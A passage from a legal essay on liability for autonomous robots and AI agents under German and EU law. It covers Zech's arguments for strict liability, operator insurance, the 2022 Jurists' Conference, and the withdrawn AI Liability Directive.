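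The development-risk defence survives, but the date used to assess it also changes. A court asks what science and technology could have revealed by the time the product left the manufacturer's control, which may be years after the sale. Suppose data from the fleet show after six months that the robots are learning to cut corners near stairs. The manufacturer can no longer defend itself by arguing that nobody could have known this on the day of the sale. Zech's argument that the kind of danger was known all along remains useful, but victims will need it less often.

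Under section 5, anyone who substantially changes a product without the manufacturer's consent, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as the manufacturer of the changed product and may also be liable. Mayrhofer similarly said that users who modify a product with their own training data might count as manufacturers under the draft directive. This partly addresses the problem of robots that learn harmful behaviour from a business customer. It does not cover ordinary users, so section 823(1) BGB still governs whether using an autonomous robot is careless.

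Courts can also help victims prove their case by ordering companies to disclose relevant evidence. In technically complex cases, they may presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely. German industry disliked these rules most. According to heise online's *Update for liability law*, the engineering associations ZVEI and VDMA feared having to reveal source code, and the German Bar Association criticised what it saw as a reversal of the burden of proof in practice. For a learning robot, however, the easier proof achieves much of what Zech wanted from his default. The toddler's parents would have to show that a defect is likely, but they probably wouldn't have to explain how the robot came to carry the pan that way.

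The German federal government's bill extends the list of harms. Private individuals can claim for medically recognised psychological harm and for the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work. Companies cannot claim under the Act, nor can anyone whose damaged property served only professional purposes.

### Software agents in 2026

In 2026 many people use software agents to send emails, book trips and buy things. Zech wrote about machines that can physically injure people, so his default does not strictly apply to these agents. But his reasoning applies at least in part, because nobody can fully predict what an agent will do with access to someone's inbox.

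The default fits users badly, because it would treat millions of people as careless for doing something that companies openly offer and most of their neighbours also do. Courts are unlikely to accept that. The exceptions fit better, because a user can confine an agent by giving it access to one folder or a small budget, and can supervise it by approving each purchase. It seems fair to expect providers to build in such limits, and to treat an agent as defective if it can delete a family's photo archive without the user's approval. Under the new law, the family could claim compensation for the photos. If the agent books the wrong flight, the loss is purely financial, and the customer has to rely on the contract with the provider.

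The checked-update rule is less helpful because it only prevents unchecked changes to the model. Many agents run on frozen models, so their rules already change only through updates, as Zech recommended. These agents can still surprise people in unfamiliar situations, and some also keep notes on earlier tasks that affect what they do later.

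## Who should bear the risk that remains when everyone takes care?

A well-made robot will sometimes hurt people even when a careful company operates it, and under the law Zech describes, those people mostly bear the cost themselves. In the last part of his 2016 chapter, he asks whether Parliament should shift that cost to manufacturers, operators or a public insurance scheme. He leans towards operators, but his conclusion lists all three options without ranking them. By 2022 he had settled on a different answer.

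### Care and activity

Zech sees liability law mainly as a way of preventing accidents. Fault liability makes people take care, because those who meet their duties pay nothing. But it gives them no reason to ask whether the activity is worth the risk that remains. Strict liability gives them that reason, because they pay for the harm even when they have taken care. It therefore affects how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it.

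Suppose a café uses a robot to carry drinks across a crowded square. The robot saves €4,000 a year in wages. Without precautions it would cause €9,000 of harm in an average year, mostly scalds and falls. Better sensors cost €1,000 a year and reduce the harm to €5,000, and any further precaution would cost more than the harm it prevented.

| Per year, with the sensors | Fault liability | Strict liability |
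|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| Cost of sensors | −€1,000 | −€1,000 |
| Damages the café pays | €0 | −€5,000 |
| **Result for the café** | **€3,000** | **−€2,000** |
| Harm that passers-by bear | −€5,000 | €0 |
| **Result for everyone together** | **−€2,000** | **−€2,000** |

Under fault liability, the café buys the sensors and keeps the robot, even though people as a whole would be better off without it. Under strict liability, the café goes back to using waiters, or runs the robot only in the early morning when the square is empty. If a new model later causes only €2,000 of harm a year, the robot is worth using again. Zech expects strict liability to make people give up an activity that isn't worth its risk until somebody improves the technology.

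In theory, a court could reach the same result under fault liability by ruling that the café was careless to use the robot at all. Zech's default for autonomous robots has roughly this effect. But judges seldom know enough about a new technology to say whether it is worth its risk. In a second text from 2020, *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz* ("Liability for Artificial Intelligence"), Zech adds that they decide after the accident, when the danger looks more obvious. Strict liability lets the companies that make or run the robots judge whether the risk is worth taking, and they usually know more.

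Nobody knows the €5,000 figure for a new kind of robot. Schäfer and Ott object in their textbook on the economics of private law that strict liability cannot influence behaviour if the companies can't recognise the risk either. Zech replies that companies can at least recognise that a new technology may have unknown dangers, and that ignorance comes in degrees. His reply is fair for a manufacturer deciding how long to test a robot, but weaker for a café owner, who has little information about the risk except the insurance premium.

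Zech also argues that strict liability need not stifle innovation. It permits an activity and puts a price on it, whereas a government that cannot assess a risk may feel it has to ban the activity. He thinks uncertainty can even be a reason for strict liability, and cites genetic engineering. Fault liability promotes new technology at the expense of the people it injures. Zech considers this unacceptable today, though early industrialisation may have worked that way. One reason he gives is that people may turn against a technology if they have to pay for its accidents.

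### Strict liability for manufacturers

Zech suggests that if Parliament allowed companies to sell autonomous robots freely, it could make the manufacturers strictly liable. His model is section 37(2) of the Genetic Engineering Act, under which makers of genetically modified products are liable even for development risks.

The main argument for making manufacturers bear this risk is that they can make robots safer, and liability would give them a strong reason to do so. If another company developed the technology, the manufacturer can normally use its licence contract to press that company for safety improvements, since new technology usually comes with patents or trade secrets. The main argument against is that manufacturers cannot calculate the risk of a new kind of robot, and may therefore keep useful robots off the market.

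Section 37(2) suits Zech's purpose less well as a model than he suggests. He calls it genuine strict liability, but it only removes the development-risk defence, and liability still requires a product defect. Zech also proposes that any statute admitting such robots should say that autonomous behaviour is not in itself a defect. If Parliament did so, the burned toddler's parents might have no defect to point to, and removing the manufacturer's defence would not help them. To achieve what Zech wants, Parliament would have to drop the defect requirement.

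### Strict liability for operators

Car keepers are strictly liable for the harm their cars cause, and this liability is backed by licensing and compulsory insurance. Zech thinks the same arrangement would suit robots, which are also useful but risky. The insurance would protect victims if the operator went bankrupt, and it would spread the cost over everyone who runs a robot. Operators would still have a reason to be careful, because insurers could charge more to those who cause accidents.

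His main worry is that operators cannot improve the technology. This matters little for ordinary cars, which are a mature product, but robots are not mature, especially autonomous ones. He answers that customers will demand safe robots anyway, as they do with other products.

That answer depends on who pays for accidents. A café that never has to compensate the people its robot scalds has little reason to spend extra on a safer model. If the café is strictly liable and its insurance premium depends on the model, it has a reason to choose a safer one, which can encourage manufacturers to improve their designs. But this works only once insurers have enough accident data to tell which models are safer, and they won't have it in the first few years, when design probably matters most.

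Zech concludes that there are good arguments for operator liability with compulsory insurance. This system has worked for cars, and it will apply to self-driving cars in any case.

### Insurance instead of liability

Parliament could also free both manufacturers and operators from most liability and compensate victims through public accident insurance. In 2016 Zech thought this was worse than either kind of strict liability, because it gives nobody a reason to build safer robots or use them more carefully. He noted that the insurer could recover money from those responsible, which would restore some of the incentive. The insurer could do this only where the exemption leaves someone liable, because it cannot take over a claim that the victim never had.

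By 2020 Zech took the idea more seriously because machines were being networked. Even under strict liability, a victim has to show whose machine caused the harm. Suppose a delivery robot swerves into a cyclist because another company's traffic service sent it wrong data. The robot's operator pays, while the company that sent the data may never be held liable and so has little reason to be more careful. In other cases the victim may not be able to identify anyone responsible.

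With accident insurance, the cyclist would only need to show that a digital system of the insured kind was an essential cause of the accident. Zech would have manufacturers and professional operators fund the scheme through contributions graded by risk, with surcharges for misconduct. The insurer could also build up knowledge about accidents, and it would be better able to take on a large manufacturer in court than an injured cyclist would be.

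This largely answers the objection he himself raised in 2016. The hard part would be defining an insured accident. Someone who trips over a broken cleaning robot in the dark has had an accident with a digital system, but the software had nothing to do with it.

### Benefit or control?

In 2016, Zech preferred that operators bear the remaining risk. This is hard to reconcile with his reason for not treating robot users like animal keepers, which is that only the manufacturer can shape what a robot learns. The same objection applies to a new statute that makes operators pay.

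Distinguishing care from activity resolves part of the conflict. A café owner cannot change what the robot learns but decides whether, where and how often to run it, and strict liability is useful because it influences such decisions. But the same is true of an animal keeper. If deciding whether and how to carry out the activity is enough to justify a statute on robots, lack of control was not a good reason for Zech to reject the comparison with animals.

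Ruth Janal, who wrote the chapter before Zech's in the same volume, thinks the lack of control should not rule out liability. Her example is a garden owner whose smart irrigation system floods the neighbour's land. She argues that people who extend what they can do by delegating a task should also bear the risk, whether they delegate to a gardener or a machine. The owner should pay even if the system learned something unexpected or a hacker took it over. The law likewise makes dog owners pay even when they lose control of their dogs.

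Janal prefers strict liability to stricter duties of care because most owners cannot check the software, and having to stand next to an irrigation system would defeat its purpose. She also doubts that victims can rely on claims against the developer or the update supplier, who may be hard to identify or based abroad.

Janal softens her rule by suggesting that owners should escape liability if they prove that the machine's autonomy did not cause the harm. The autonomy risk would count as the cause only if the machine behaved worse than the situation required. At first, the machine would have to do at least as well as a careful person and also meet current technical standards. A pedestrian might therefore get no compensation if the robot that hit her did as well as anyone could have expected. For software that controls no separate object, such as a bidding agent in an online auction, Janal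 would look to whoever has power over the agent, which is often the developer or the provider rather than the customer.

Gerhard Wagner draws the opposite conclusion from the loss of control. He argues that if software now makes the decisions users used to make, its manufacturer should bear more of the cost, and he rejects strict liability for operators. Janal's own principle partly supports him, because manufacturers profit from robots at least as much as garden owners do.

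Wagner seems to be right about families, who can't compare accident rates or bargain with a manufacturer. His argument is weaker for a company that runs five hundred delivery robots, because the company chooses their routes and hours, maintains them and may train them. Victims can also find such a company easily.

### Zech's answer of 2022

Zech's later work moved towards this division. In his 2020 text on liability, he explained that automation shifts influence from drivers to programmers, and that learning shifts it again to trainers, who may work for the manufacturer or the operator. He also distinguished professional operators, such as companies with fleets of automated cars, from owners who know little about the risks. For now, he wanted courts to adapt duties of care and the burden of proof. Later, Parliament could introduce strict liability for clearly defined systems. In the long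 run, once nobody could avoid digital systems in daily life, it could consider accident insurance.

Zech proposed strict liability for digital systems that directly control hardware and are networked, able to learn, or both. It would apply to manufacturers and to operators whose main business is running such systems, because they can reduce the risk at the lowest cost. Consumers and most small businesses would remain subject to fault liability. Zech developed the plan in an expert report for the German Jurists' Conference (Deutscher Juristentag), a lawyers' association whose non-binding resolutions carry weight in debates on legislation. A working group of the German states' justice ministries, Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, summarised it in *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023) ("Liability Issues of Artificial Intelligence").

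One of Zech's main reasons is again that so many parties contribute to networked machines. If the manufacturer and the operator both took care and the victim cannot prove that a third party caused the harm, she gets nothing. Courts could reverse the burden of proof, but he thinks this would not cover the whole risk and that it would take years before anyone could rely on the case law.

Zech also seems to have softened his view that unpredictability alone makes an autonomous robot defective. In the report, he gives a narrower example of a design defect, a system that keeps learning in public without any safeguards because its programmers set no adequate limits on what it can learn.

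At its meeting in Bonn in September 2022, the Conference's civil law section voted for much of this. It called for strict liability of manufacturers even without a product defect, which avoids the weakness of the genetic engineering model. It also called for strict liability of operators, but only where a system endangers people and property about as much as cars and aircraft do. In both cases it wanted separate rules for each sector, graded by autonomy and risk. It also wanted operators of all digital systems, however simple, to be liable for a system's misbehaviour unless they proved they had taken care.

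The section disagreed with Zech about consumers and wanted to hold them strictly liable like any other operator, but it published no reasons. The threshold makes this less harsh, since few households own a robot as dangerous as a car, and those that own a car already have insurance. A family with a cleaning robot would have more reason to worry about the burden of proof.

### Could the robot itself be liable?

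Zech briefly considers legal personality for robots. If robots ever developed a real personality, the law might recognise them as persons, but he points out that it has not done so even for animals with self-awareness. Parliament could instead create a legal entity, separate from the robot and similar to a company, to pay for the harm the robot causes. The entity would need a human representative, some capital and probably an entry in a public register, and Zech thinks it impractical to ask private users to set one up for every household robot. Janal adds that the entity's money would sit idle, because it could be used only to pay damages or insurance premiums.

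The legal theorist Gunther Teubner has made a more modest proposal. He would give autonomous software agents partial legal capacity to address what he regards as a constantly growing gap in responsibility. The law could then treat an agent's wrong decision much like an employee's and make the company behind the agent pay. Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* ("Software Agents with Legal Capacity"), replied that this status is neither necessary nor suitable for handling the risks Teubner identified, and accused him of wrongly treating software as human.

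Auer is right at least that Teubner's scheme isn't necessary. A person or company still pays in the end, and Parliament can achieve that by naming them in a statute. The scheme does have one advantage over fault liability, in that a court could examine what the software did wrong without having to find a careless human.

### The EU's choice

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose strict liability for operators. Voss (2020), the member in charge of the draft, had outlined it in *Haftung des Betreibers* ("Liability of the Operator"). Operators of high-risk AI systems would be liable for any harm not caused by force majeure and would need insurance. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they proved that they had taken care. These operators would also have to pay for harm caused by hackers who could not be found or had no money.

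Parliament's text covered "frontend operators", who have some control over the risk of using the system, and "backend operators", who continuously define its features and provide data and essential support. Manufacturers that maintain and update their products would often be backend operators. But if someone else was the frontend operator, product liability law would take precedence for these manufacturers, making them liable only for defects.

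It therefore mattered whether an ordinary user counted as a frontend operator. The working group thought that one did, citing an article by Burchardi, but Zech disagreed in a 2022 article. If Zech was right, a manufacturer that kept updating a high-risk household robot might be its only operator and therefore strictly liable, which is close to what he wanted. On the working group's reading, the family would be strictly liable, while the company that designed the robot would pay only for defects. Burchardi supported strict liability in general but wanted to exempt end users because they usually know too little to prevent the harm.

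The Commission did not follow Parliament. On 28 September 2022, five days after the Jurists' Conference ended, it published a draft AI Liability Directive (Europäische Kommission, *Richtlinie über KI-Haftung*, 2022). The draft only made it easier to prove fault. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence and could presume certain facts unless the company disproved them. The German states' justice ministers welcomed that the draft did not introduce new strict liability for manufacturers and operators.

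Their working group had argued that strict liability requires a special danger, meaning harm that is unusually likely or severe. It thought that learning and networking mainly make accidents harder to explain, so changing the rules of evidence is enough. This is a good argument where somebody was careless and the victim cannot prove it, but new rules of evidence do not help victims when everybody took care, because even perfect evidence would only confirm that nobody has to pay. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the particular robot is, and the working group and the Jurists' Conference are closer on this point than their conclusions suggest.

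In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. The EU's new product liability rules went ahead, but they are aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain. That leaves national parliaments to decide whether operators should be strictly liable, and Germany still has no such rule for robots in general.
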